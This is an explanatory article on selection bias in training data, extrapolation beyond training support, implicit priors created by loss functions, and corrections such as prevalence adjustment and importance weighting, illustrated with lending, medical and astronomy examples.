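# Selection Bias in Training Data and Extrapolation Beyond It

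## What do selection bias, training support and extrapolation mean?

How people gather training examples affects what a machine-learning model later predicts. *Selection bias* is a systematic difference between the training examples and the cases on which people intend to use the model. *Extrapolation* is prediction for inputs outside the region the training examples cover, or where examples are so scarce that they barely constrain the prediction.

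Selection bias and extrapolation can each occur without the other. A survey may reach every kind of household and still include too many pensioners. A complete and accurate record of a river's level contains no flood higher than the highest so far, but a higher one will eventually come. The subject therefore involves two questions: how the proportions of the examples affect predictions inside the region the data cover, and what determines predictions outside it, where no example constrains them.

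### Learning from a sample

In supervised learning every example is a pair: an input x, say a loan application, and an output y, say whether the borrower repaid. A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction h(x) falls from the true y. The aim is a model h with a low expected loss over the *target distribution* p(x, y), the distribution of cases on which people will use it:

expected loss = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ], with (x, y) ~ p(x, y)

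Nobody knows p(x, y) in full, so the learning algorithm minimises the average over the n examples at hand:

average training loss = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the usual justification for using the average loss over a sample. If the examples are independent draws from the target distribution, this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss of any fixed h. A flexible model can still memorise its training examples, so practitioners hold some examples back as a test set and measure the loss there.

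Holding examples back guards against memorising. It does nothing against selection bias, because the held-back examples came in through the same door as the rest. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, made this precise for machine learning, taking up a problem that the economist James Heckman had treated for survey data. Each case carries a selection variable s, with s = 1 if the case enters the data and s = 0 if it does not. Training examples then come from p(x, y | s = 1), while the model has to work on p(x, y). Bayes' rule connects the two:

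p(x, y | s = 1) = p(x, y) · P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1)

The factor P(s = 1 | x, y) is the chance that a case with features x and outcome y gets into the data. If one kind of borrower is twice as likely to get in as another, the training set over-represents the first kind by a factor of two relative to the second. Loss on a held-out test set estimates the expected loss given s = 1 rather than the expected loss over the whole population, and more data of the same kind only make that estimate more precise. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019) remark in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* that problems of representativeness do not vanish as the training set grows.

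The resulting error can make a model look better or worse than it is. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model whose probabilities were exactly right. Across all patients, the model identified 75% of positive cases. It appeared to identify 63% when the records held mostly patients who were hard to classify, and 85% when they held mostly easy ones. When selection depended only on the outcome, the figure stayed at 75% because the recorded positives were still a representative sample of all positives, but the predicted probabilities no longer matched the frequencies in the records. In a more realistic simulation, the model advised doctors against ordering laboratory tests whose results were predictable. Those easy cases then dropped out of the later data, and measured performance fell short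 of actual performance by up to 20%. The team warned that an error this large could get a useful tool withdrawn by mistake.

Most machine-learning benchmarks rely on test sets drawn from the same distribution as the training data, on an assumption that *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls rarely justified. In one well-known case, developers trained the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, on data from three healthcare systems. Hospitals across the United States adopted it, and critics later found that it generalised poorly. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, suggest that forecasting its performance on the wider population might have prevented this. Such a forecast needs information from outside the training set. Even their method, which gives only an upper bound on the loss, requires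 means and variances from the target population and full records of at least some of the variables that drive selection.

### One lender, three faults

A lender only learns whether an applicant repays if it grants the loan, so its training data consist of people it accepted. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply, and the lender's model uses only each applicant's credit-score band.

| Score band | Applicants | Would default | Accepted | Defaults among accepted |
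|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 30 (10%) | 270 | 27 (10%) |
| Middle | 400 | 120 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Low | 300 | 180 (60%) | 0 | no data |

In the high and middle bands, the loans on file differ from the applicants only in the proportion from each band. High-score borrowers are 43% of the applicants in these two bands but 77% of the loans on file. Within each band, the default rate on file is the true one. A model that estimates the bands separately therefore gets both rates right, although its middle-band estimate rests on only 80 loans. A model too simple to separate the bands gives too much weight to the high band. If it estimates a single default rate for both, it gets 14.6% from the loans on file, but the correct rate for the applicants is 21.4%.

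The problem in the low band is different because there is no data to estimate from. A model will still produce a number for a low-band application, but that number depends on the model's form. A straight line through 10% and 30% continues to 50%. A decision tree, which sorts applicants into groups and predicts each group's average, would group the low band with the middle one and predict 30%. The true rate is 60%, and the loans on file give no reason to prefer either prediction.

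Suppose a loan officer reads documents that the model never sees. The officer still accepts 80 middle-band applicants, but they now include 70 of the 280 who would repay and only 10 of the 120 who would default. The recorded default rate for the middle band drops to 12.5%, although the true rate is 30%. Selection now depends on the outcome, even among applicants who look identical to the model, so the data show a false relation between input and output. Held-out loans from the same file would show the same 12.5% rate, so testing on them would not reveal the error.

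Real lending data contain some mixture of these faults. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses an unusual set of 1,967 micro-loans in Spain that the lender Monedo had approved at random. Of these, 66% went bad, meaning at least three consecutive months of arrears, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans Monedo had approved in the ordinary way. The gap proves that selection took place, but not which fault produced it. The researchers cannot measure how much unrecorded factors influenced the decisions, but they suspect the effect was small, because approval was fully automated and a correction designed for such factors performed poorly. Elsewhere, staff do override models. The paper gives the example of an applicant with a court judgment for debt, whom staff may reject despite a good score.

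The same team simulated a lending market in which the true outcomes were known. For one input, no accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1, although applicants as a whole were most concentrated in that range. Testing the lender's model on accepted applicants gave an estimated bad-loan rate of about 1.4% among the people it would approve, compared with about 21% when tested on a representative sample.

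### Covariate shift and label shift

The selection formula also shows which parts of the target distribution selection leaves unchanged. Zadrozny distinguishes four cases. If s is independent of both x and y, the training set is an unbiased random sample. If s depends only on the input, so that P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1 | x), then the inputs appear with the wrong frequencies, but p(y | x, s = 1) = p(y | x) wherever data exist. This is an instance of *covariate shift*, a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. The high and middle bands in the table fit that description, as long as the loan officer does not influence selection.

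Selection may instead depend only on the output. Suppose a lender saves space by storing every default but only one in ten repaid loans. This raises the share of defaults in its file without changing what a typical defaulter looks like. This is *label shift*, also called target shift ("target" means the output), in which p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms, as a motivating example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. During an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms as before. A patient with a given cough is therefore more likely to have the disease, so p(y | x) generally does change under label shift.

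The loan officer's file belongs to Zadrozny's remaining case, in which no independence holds. Zadrozny concludes that one cannot hope to learn the relation between input and output from such a sample without also having the variables that governed selection, for both rejected and accepted cases.

Papers use "covariate shift" in different senses, so readers need to check which one is meant. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the exchange of gases and energy between ecosystems and the air, uses the term for any change in p(x), whether or not p(y | x) stays fixed. The standard corrections rely on the narrower sense, in which p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays fixed. Kimura and Hino trace this sense to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's work of 2000.

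### Support, overlap and extrapolation

The *training support* is the region of inputs where the training distribution puts positive probability, in symbols the set of all x with p(x | s = 1) > 0. Selection can shrink this region but never enlarge it, so it always lies inside the support of the target distribution, a point that Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, derive directly from the definition of s. The two coincide when every kind of case had a real chance of entering the data:

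P(s = 1 | x, y) > 0 wherever p(x, y) > 0

This condition is *overlap*; other authors write "positivity" or "common support". The lender's file violates it, since no low-band applicant could get a loan.

Overlap is in tension with the requirement that selection depend on x alone. To meet that requirement, x must include everything that influenced the decision, so Zadrozny advises adding those variables to the model's input even if they have no direct bearing on the outcome. But each added variable divides the cases more finely, which makes it more likely that some kind of case was never selected. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, analyse this tension for studies that compare treated with untreated patients, and conclude that overlap is a stronger assumption than investigators probably realise. Monedo's data record 2,409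 features per application but include fewer than 40,000 accepted loans. Thirty yes-or-no features alone would allow more than a billion combinations.

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) defines extrapolation in a strict sense, as predicting y for an input x outside the support of the source (training) distribution, such as recognising a dog from a camera angle that appears in no training photograph. The paper notes that the problem is ill-posed without assumptions that relate the new input to the training data. Other definitions include one based on the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

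The strict definition is too narrow in practice because support is a property of the distribution, and a finite sample doesn't show where it ends. An input can have positive probability and still lie far from every recorded example. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) deals with this situation, where test cases come from the same distribution as the training data but are more extreme than anything in the sample. Such cases are improbable but bound to occur in the long run. A region without data provides no information, so any statistical guarantee there depends on an added assumption. Flexible models such as neural networks make almost no assumptions, which works well between data points but, according to the review, leaves their behaviour arbitrary where data are missing.

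*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a toy case. The task is to recognise strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and the training set contains only two such strings. A rule that compares the lengths of the blocks fits the training set perfectly, but so does a rule that lists the two strings. Both would also pass any test confined to the same short strings. A learning method that prefers the shortest rule that fits may well choose the list, which fails on every longer string.

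### Inputs and outputs in a language model

A language model fits the same scheme, with text in place of loan applications. Training starts with *pretraining* on a *corpus*, a very large collection of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the input is the sequence of tokens so far and the output is the next token. Pretraining maximises the sum of log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over the corpus, which amounts to minimising a loss of −log P per token (notation slightly adapted from *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes the usual steps of *post-training*, which comes next. The model first gets more next-token training on pairs of instruction and response, with only the response counting towards the loss. Preference tuning then makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one.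 Many developers add reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. By this stage, the input is a user's prompt and the output is a whole response.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document every stage of training for a family of models whose data are public. The models were pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. They then trained on 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text they can handle. For pretraining, the team selected a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and deliberately repeated text that it rated highly. The selection variable s is therefore a count of how often a document appears instead of a yes or no.

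Language models differ from the lending example in two ways. The lender could in principle approve a random sample of its applicants, as Monedo did, but nobody has a list of the requests that people will one day type into a language model. The relation between input and output in pretraining text also differs somewhat from the one users want. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose to explain common mistakes, so a model that has had only pretraining may continue the word "Answer" with an error and still be predicting text correctly. A perfectly representative sample of textbooks would not fix this problem. Post-training is meant to fix it by supplying responses that always carry out the instruction.

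## How does the make-up of a training set become a prior in the model?

A model learns the proportions of its training set, and these become an *implicit prior*, an unstated assumption about which answers are likely before seeing the input. For example, a language model that continues "Answer" with a textbook's deliberate mistake reflects how often such mistakes occur in textbooks. For the common loss functions, this prior can be found with a short derivation.

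### From the loss function to the prior

Suppose a model learns with squared loss, (a − y)², where a is its prediction for an input x. Over the training examples with that input, the expected loss is

E_train[(a − y)² | x] = a² − 2a · E_train[y | x] + E_train[y² | x]

The derivative of the expected squared loss with respect to the prediction a is 2a − 2 · E_train[y | x], which is zero at a = E_train[y | x]. The second derivative is 2, so this point is a minimum. A model flexible enough to vary its prediction independently for each input therefore minimizes the loss by predicting the mean of y given x under the training distribution. *Optimal Neural Summarisation for Full-Field Weak Lensing Cosmological Implicit Inference* (Lanzieri, Zeghal and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof and shows that absolute loss, |a − y|, leads to the median instead.

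With log loss, the model outputs a whole distribution q(y | x), and its loss is −log q(y | x) for the y that occurred. No output does better than the training distribution's own p_train(y | x), because

E_train[−log q(y | x)] − E_train[−log p_train(y | x)] = E_train[KL(p_train(· | x) ‖ q(· | x))] ≥ 0

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for networks that take a whole data set as input.

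Bayes' rule shows what the optimal output contains:

p_train(y | x) = p_train(x | y) · p_train(y) / p_train(x)

The factor p_train(x | y) is the likelihood, which measures how well a given y accounts for the input. The factor p_train(y) is the implicit prior, the share of training examples with output y. Training with log loss fits the model to the whole posterior distribution, p_train(y | x), and training with squared loss fits it to the posterior mean, so the prior affects both.

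The training loss determines what a model predicts when the evidence is ambiguous. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, gave three forecasting models a series that switched at random between 0 and 1. TimesFM, trained with squared loss, tended towards the mean. Chronos-Bolt uses a loss related to absolute error and tended towards the median, which here can be any value from 0 to 1. Chronos uses log loss and forecast either 0 or 1. When the series followed a regular pattern, the three forecasts were similar.

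Wrong proportions in a training set are not always harmful, because covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not p(y | x). Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* that undersampling part of the input space mostly makes a Bayesian model more uncertain there, whereas undersampling one label invalidates its decision boundary. Even a prior with exactly the right proportions can mislead, depending on how people use the predictions.

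### Shrinkage towards the training mean

Suppose the true values of some quantity y follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in the training set. An instrument records x = y + noise, where the noise also has mean 0 and variance 1. For a prior variance τ² and a noise variance σ², the optimal prediction under squared loss is

E_train[y | x] = x · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here both variances are 1, so the prediction is half the measurement. For a measurement of 2, the model predicts 1, which is correct on average because a true value of 1 with an error of +1 is more common than a true value of 3 with an error of −1. Halving the measurement also reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5.

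If every member of a group has a true value of 2, their measurements average 2 and their predictions average 1. Individual predictions scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Enlarging the group reduces the standard error of its mean prediction but not the bias. With 10,000 members, the standard error is 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, but the bias is still 1, or 200 standard errors.

Statisticians call this effect attenuation bias or regression dilution. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives the same factor for linear regression, in the form 1/(1 + (σ_x/σ_range)²), where σ_x is the measurement error in the input and σ_range is the spread of its true values. The factor does not depend on the number of training examples. Ting applies it to inferring the properties of stars from their spectra. For a single spectral feature with a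 typical spread, predictions shrink by 1% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, by 10% at a ratio of 30 and by half at a ratio of 10. Combining many correlated features helps, but even then a bias of about 1% remained at a ratio of 100.

Ting argues that the distribution of the training sample does not cause the bias, since the bias appears even when the training values are spread evenly between −5 and 5. The follow-up paper, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), adds that attenuation has nothing to do with a shortage of extreme examples. A balanced training set does not remove the effect, but the size of the effect depends on σ_range, the spread of the training values. If the spread equals the measurement error, the attenuation factor is 0.5, and doubling the spread raises it to 0.8. A model trained on a wider range therefore shrinks its predictions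 less, but its prior is too wide for ordinary cases.

### What happens when people pool predictions

Scientists often use a model to label a large catalogue and then average the labels. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, warn that this amplifies the model's implicit prior, and they built a toy example in which this is the only problem.

Each simulated star has an age between 0 and 14 and a "guiding radius", roughly the size of its orbit around the centre of the galaxy. Stars with small orbits tend to be older. Each star also has an artificial spectrum of 110 numbers that carries a little information about its age. Hogg and Villar trained a small neural network, flexible enough to model the data, on 4,096 spectra with measured ages, without giving it the radius. They then used it to predict ages for 100,000 other stars from the same distribution.

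On 2,048 held-out stars, the predictions were noisy but showed no strong bias. Hogg and Villar then averaged the 100,000 predicted ages by radius. Near both ends of the radius range, the averages differed from the true relation by up to 30 standard errors. The 4,096 measured ages in the training set gave a less precise but correct answer. Hogg and Villar advise investigators who want the relation between age and radius to use only the training set, not the much larger catalogue.

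The held-out check could hardly have revealed the problem. If predictions are conditional means, then among all stars with a predicted age of 5, the average true age is 5. The shrinkage appears only when one groups stars by true age or by a related quantity the model was not given, such as radius. Hogg and Villar stress that the prior in this example is the right one for the test stars. A shift between training and test data would tend to make the problem worse.

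Policy research has the same problem. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, trained networks to predict a 0–100 wealth index from satellite images of about 69,000 survey locations in 30 African countries. The predictions explained roughly three quarters of the variance, but when true wealth rose by one point, predicted wealth rose by only 0.79 on average, so poor places looked richer than they were and rich places looked poorer. Using such predictions to compare places with and without an aid project therefore underestimates the project's effect. If predictions follow kY + m plus independent noise, where Y is true wealth, the estimated effect of a randomly assigned project is k times the true one. In a simulation with known effects, the uncorrected estimates rose by only about 0.535 for each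 additional unit of true effect.

One remedy is to estimate k and m on held-out data and invert the line. In the simulation, this brought the slope to 1.008. Tweedie's correction, which shifts each prediction according to how steeply the density of predictions rises or falls around it, brought the slope to 0.995. On real district averages, Tweedie's correction raised the slope only from 0.83 to 0.90, though the slope reached 0.99 in districts with at least 100 survey locations. Pettersson and colleagues also tried a training loss that penalises errors at the extremes, which gave a slope of 0.99 but reduced the share of variance explained to between 0.67 and 0.70.

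These remedies reduce one kind of error but increase another. In the worked example, k is 0.5, and dividing each prediction by 0.5 returns the raw measurement. This corrects the group average but doubles the mean squared error for individuals. Hogg and Villar doubt that such corrections work in general because there is rarely enough validation data to measure the bias. Pettersson and colleagues, however, could set aside a fifth of a very large survey to measure it.

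### Combining likelihoods instead

Hogg and Villar recommend combining data through their likelihoods, before any prior enters. Suppose n cases share the same unknown y. The correct posterior contains the prior once:

p(y | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(y) · p(x₁ | y) · … · p(xₙ | y)

Multiplying the n separate posteriors instead gives

p(y | x₁) · … · p(y | xₙ) ∝ p(y)ⁿ · p(x₁ | y) · … · p(xₙ | y)

and the prior now counts n times. In the example with 10,000 members and an average measurement of 2, the first formula gives an estimate of 1.9998, the second an estimate of 1.

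In practice, an ordinary regression model outputs a single number, and the likelihood can't be reconstructed from it. One solution is to use a generative model that predicts the data from the label. Another is to treat the network's output as a measurement and find out how it behaves. *LyαNNA* (Nayak, Walther and colleagues, 2024) does this for the Lyman-alpha forest, the pattern of absorption lines that hydrogen between the galaxies leaves in the light of distant quasars.

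Their network estimates two properties of this gas, its temperature at average density and how temperature varies with density. The training spectra came from simulations run on a grid of 121 combinations of the two values. When the true combination lay near the edge of the grid, the average prediction fell closer to the centre. Extending the grid made the errors more symmetrical but did not remove the bias. Since the average predictions lay close to a straight line, a linear map fitted to validation data could correct them.

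Nayak and colleagues then ran simulated spectra for each of the 121 combinations through the network and recorded the mean and scatter of its outputs. They interpolated between the combinations to get the likelihood of an output for any true values within the range of the grid. They could then combine many spectra and apply a prior once, at the end. They could also have chosen a different prior within that range.

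### Prevalence in classification

In classification, the implicit prior is the share of each class in the training set. Suppose half the patients in a training set are sick, and a new patient's results are nine times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one (a likelihood ratio of 9). The training odds of 1:1 become 9:1, and a well-trained model outputs a 90% probability that the patient is sick. If doctors use the model to screen a population in which 1% are sick, the odds before the test are 1:99. The same results raise them to 9:99, or 1:11, so the true probability is 8.3%.

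Le Folgoc and colleagues describe a data set of 357 malignant and 322 benign lung nodules, with features such as diameter, location and the patient's smoking habits. A simple network classified about 75% of them correctly, with similar error rates for both kinds. If only 1 nodule in 100 were malignant, then out of 10,000 nodules the network would flag about 75 malignant ones and 2,475 benign ones, so fewer than 3% of the flagged nodules would be malignant. A classifier that always answers "benign" would be 99% accurate in that population, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of usefulness.

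If the shares of the classes are known, the correction is simple:

p_target(y | x) ∝ p_train(y | x) · p_target(y) / p_train(y)

Dividing by p_train(y) removes the implicit prior so that multiplying by p_target(y) can apply the right one. For the patient above, "sick" gets 0.9 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.018 and "healthy" gets 0.1 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.198. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 8.3% for "sick". This correction needs no retraining. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls it prior probability adjustment, and it dates back to work by Marco Saerens and colleagues in 2002.

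The formula assumes label shift, so sick patients must look the same in the training set as in use. This assumption fails if clinicians leave out trivial or ambiguous cases when they put together a balanced data set, which Le Folgoc and colleagues say can happen. The model's probabilities must also be right for the training distribution. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) point out that those of modern neural networks typically are not, and recommend recalibrating them first. Without recalibration, if an overconfident model outputs 99% where 90% is correct, the formula returns 50% instead of 8.3%. The formula also requires knowing or estimating the prevalence in the target population.

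Many practitioners leave the probabilities alone and raise the threshold for an alarm. In this example, a true probability of 50% corresponds to an output of 99%, so the threshold would move from 50% to 99%. Le Folgoc and colleagues consider it misguided to repair predictions when the fault lies in the training data, since the model may already have learned wrong associations. They change the training objective instead, replacing p(y | x, w) for a model with parameters w by

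p(y | x, w) / p(y | w)

The denominator is the probability the model gives to the label without seeing the input. In a population where nearly everyone is healthy, a model therefore gains little from predicting "benign" and more from using the features. If a model has learned p_train(y | x) exactly, correcting its output is already exact, so their objection applies mainly to models that are too simple or have too little data.

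### Priors that people choose on purpose

When the training data come from a simulator, researchers choose the proportions. In *simulation-based inference* they draw parameter values from a prior, simulate data from each, and train a network to recover the parameters from the data. The network then approximates the posterior under that prior. The result also depends on the loss used in training. Lanzieri and colleagues used networks to condense simulated maps of gravitational lensing, the bending of light by matter, before estimating cosmological parameters. Squared loss preserves only the posterior mean, and the analysis using it reached 81% of the precision score of a full reference analysis. The analysis using a loss that maximises the information shared between summary and parameters reached 100%.

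*Prior-data fitted networks* extend this idea from one simulator to many prediction problems. The best known is TabPFN, a model for tables of data that Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. Each training example is a small data set. A program draws a random rule for generating data, uses it to fill a table, and hides the outputs of some rows. The network receives the complete rows and learns, with log loss, to predict the hidden outputs. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN's pretraining used about 130 million such data sets, generated from random systems of cause and effect between columns. When a user supplies a real table, the network predicts the missing outputs in a single pass, without changing its weights.

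By the derivation above, the best possible network of this kind outputs

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) · p(t | D) dt

where D is the set of complete rows and t is a rule for generating data. The term p(t | D) is proportional to p(D | t) · p(t), and p(t) is how often the program drew the rule t. The prior is now over entire prediction problems, and the rows of the user's table are the evidence.

Hülskamp and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach this ideal. They used a prior simple enough for a slow but accurate sampling method to serve as a reference, and found only a small gap. Where the gap appeared depended on the make-up of the pretraining data. The network deviated on small tables when the sizes of the synthetic tables were uniformly distributed, and on large tables when the distribution favoured small sizes. Independently trained networks also disagreed on some predictions,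 and more synthetic data barely reduced the disagreement. In one family of small models, the rate fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. The researchers suspect that the networks disagree on cases that are rare under the prior and so contribute little to the training loss.

Even a perfect network is optimal only for problems that occur as often in reality as in its prior. Hülskamp and colleagues divide real problems into those the prior could generate, though perhaps with the wrong frequency, and those to which it gives zero probability. Reweighting can in principle fix the first group but cannot fix the second, just as no weight could create data about the lender's low-band applicants. How large this error is for real tables remains an open question. New kinds of data therefore need new priors. *Survival In-Context* (2026), which deals with the time until an event such as death, required a new prior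 designed for records that end before the event has happened.

A deliberate prior can also contain assumptions its designers did not intend. The standard theory of prior-data fitted networks assumes that the rule producing the inputs is independent of the rule linking inputs to outputs. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that common priors violate this assumption, even in simple settings. The network then infers information about the link from the inputs alone, including those of the row it has to predict. It can therefore learn from rows without outputs, but if the true process lies outside the prior, it may fit the inputs better but the outputs worse.

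### When the prior fades and when it dominates

The more informative an input is, the less the prior influences the prediction. In the regression example, averaging n independent measurements of the same case gives the evidence a weight of n/(n + 1), which is 50% for one measurement, 90% for nine and 99% for 99. In classification, the likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. The table compares the predictions of a model trained at 50% prevalence with the correct probabilities at 1% prevalence.

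| Likelihood ratio | Model's output | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 50% | 1% |
| 9 | 90% | 8.3% |
| 99 | 99% | 50% |
| 9,900 | 99.99% | 99% |

More training examples do not weaken the prior's influence, because they help the model learn the training posterior more exactly, and that posterior includes the prior. More informative inputs do weaken it. Hogg and Villar note that the bias in their toy example shrinks as the spectra become more informative about age. They made the spectra uninformative on purpose, and say that such spectra are common when astronomers study ages and subtle differences in composition. In a prior-data fitted network, a longer input table supplies more evidence, and the side effect that Kobialka and colleagues describe disappears as the posterior concentrates on one rule. However, a rule with prior probability zero stays at zero however long the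 table is.

At the other extreme, when the input contains no information about the target, a model trained on squared loss predicts the training mean, which is the best single prediction that ignores the input (the optimal constant solution). This prediction may not look like a guess. In the lensing study by Lanzieri and colleagues, the maps contained almost no information about the Hubble parameter, which describes how fast the universe expands. Five different analyses still put it between 0.662 and 0.670, each with an error of about 0.06, because they all started from the same prior.

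## When can selection bias be corrected?

The prevalence correction in the previous section divides out the training proportions of the outputs, and importance weighting does the same for the inputs. Importance weighting is exact if selection depends only on the input x and every input that can occur in the target distribution can also occur in the training distribution. Even then, a finite sample may be too small for the weighting to help. Correcting for selection that depends on the outcome requires stronger assumptions or additional data.

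### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same in training and in use, so the two distributions differ only by the ratio

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x)

This ratio is the importance weight. Multiplying each training loss by it gives

E_train[w(x) · ℓ(h(x), y)] = ∫∫ [p_target(x) / p_train(x)] · ℓ(h(x), y) · p_train(x) · p(y | x) dx dy = E_target[ℓ(h(x), y)]

because p_train(x) cancels, which requires overlap. Kimura and Hino credit the method for covariate shift to Shimodaira's work of 2000, and the version for sample selection to Zadrozny's paper of 2004, where the weight takes the form P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x).

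In the lending example, the lender accepted 90% of high-band applicants, 20% of middle-band applicants and 50% of the two bands together. The weight is therefore 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for a high-band loan and 0.5/0.2 = 5/2 for a middle-band loan. With these weights, the 27 high-band defaults count as 15 and the 24 middle-band defaults count as 60. That makes 75 defaults out of 350 loans, or 21.4%, which is the correct default rate for all applicants in the two bands. The weight is undefined for the low band because its acceptance rate is zero.

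A model that estimates the bands separately needs no correction. Shimodaira found more generally that weighting matters for a parametric model when it is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. The weights then determine where the model makes its errors. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues extended this result to kernel ridge regression, a family of models that ranges from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the sample grows, the unweighted model converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, and the weighted model to the best approximation for the target inputs. If the family contains the true function, the two approximations are the same. More flexible models come closer to that case, which may be one reason they often handle covariate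 shift without weights.

Weights can also correct a model's evaluation. Kimura and Hino describe importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies the loss on each held-out example by that example's weight to give an almost unbiased estimate of the target loss. They also cite experiments in which weighted estimates were consistently too low. For credit scoring, Kozodoi and colleagues concluded that correcting a model's evaluation is much more promising than correcting its training by inferring labels for rejected applicants.

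### Estimating the weights

The weight w(x) is usually unknown, but estimating it requires only inputs from the target distribution, not their outcomes. A lender has these inputs because rejected applicants also fill in forms. If x takes few values, the lender can estimate the weights from the share of applicants with each value who entered the data. With continuous features, it can group similar cases and count within each group, or train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a probability c that an input comes from the target sample, the weight is c/(1 − c). Kernel mean matching doesn't estimate these probabilities. It chooses weights that make the average features of the training set match those of the target sample.

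Cortes and colleagues worked out how much errors in the weights can cost. For the counting method and a class of regularised models, they bounded the difference in target loss between exact and estimated weights by a quantity proportional to

B² · √(log m′ / (p₀ · n))

Here B is the largest inverse selection probability (true or estimated), m′ the number of distinct training inputs, p₀ the probability of the rarest input and n the size of the unlabelled sample. The rarest input appears roughly p₀ · n times in that sample. If an input has a 1% chance of selection, B is at least 100 and B² is at least 10,000. The bound describes the worst case, but the difficulty does lie in the rare cases that need large weights.

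The team also tested the methods on nine regression data sets with artificial selection. Exact weights and weights estimated from counts in the leaves of a decision tree both reduced the error on all nine. On the data set bank32nh, the normalised squared error was 0.90 without weights, 0.61 with exact weights and 0.64 with the decision-tree weights. Kernel mean matching increased the error on four of the nine. The experiment's design favoured correction, because the team tried ten random selection patterns per data set and picked the one for which exact weights made the most difference.

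### Why overlap on paper is not enough

Suppose the training inputs follow a normal distribution N(0, 1), the target inputs follow N(d, 1), and the exact weights are available. Both densities are positive everywhere, so overlap holds for every d. The weight is

w(x) = exp(dx − d²/2)

and its mean square over the training distribution is

E_train[w²] = E_train[exp(2dx − d²)] = exp(2d² − d²) = exp(d²)

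The average weight is 1, so a larger mean square means that fewer examples carry most of the weight. A common measure, the effective sample size, divides the number of examples by the mean squared weight. For the 350 loans in the lending example, the mean squared weight is 1.67 and the effective sample size 210. For 10,000 normally distributed examples it falls much faster:

| Shift between training and target | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size |
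|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in one coordinate | 1.09 | 9,139 |
| 1 in one coordinate | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 2 in one coordinate | 55 | 183 |
| 3 in one coordinate | 8,103 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 in each of 100 independent coordinates | 8,103 | 1.2 |

With d = 3, half of the target cases lie above 3, but only about 13 of the 10,000 training examples do. A sixth of the target cases lie above 4, where there is usually no training example. The last row of the table follows because the weights of independent coordinates multiply, and 100 × 0.3² = 9 = 3². In each coordinate the two distributions share 88% of their area, so plotting the features one at a time would not reveal the problem. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) proves that adding features can never increase the effective sample size of the exact weights. Following Zadrozny's advice to include every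 variable that influenced selection can therefore reduce the effective sample size.

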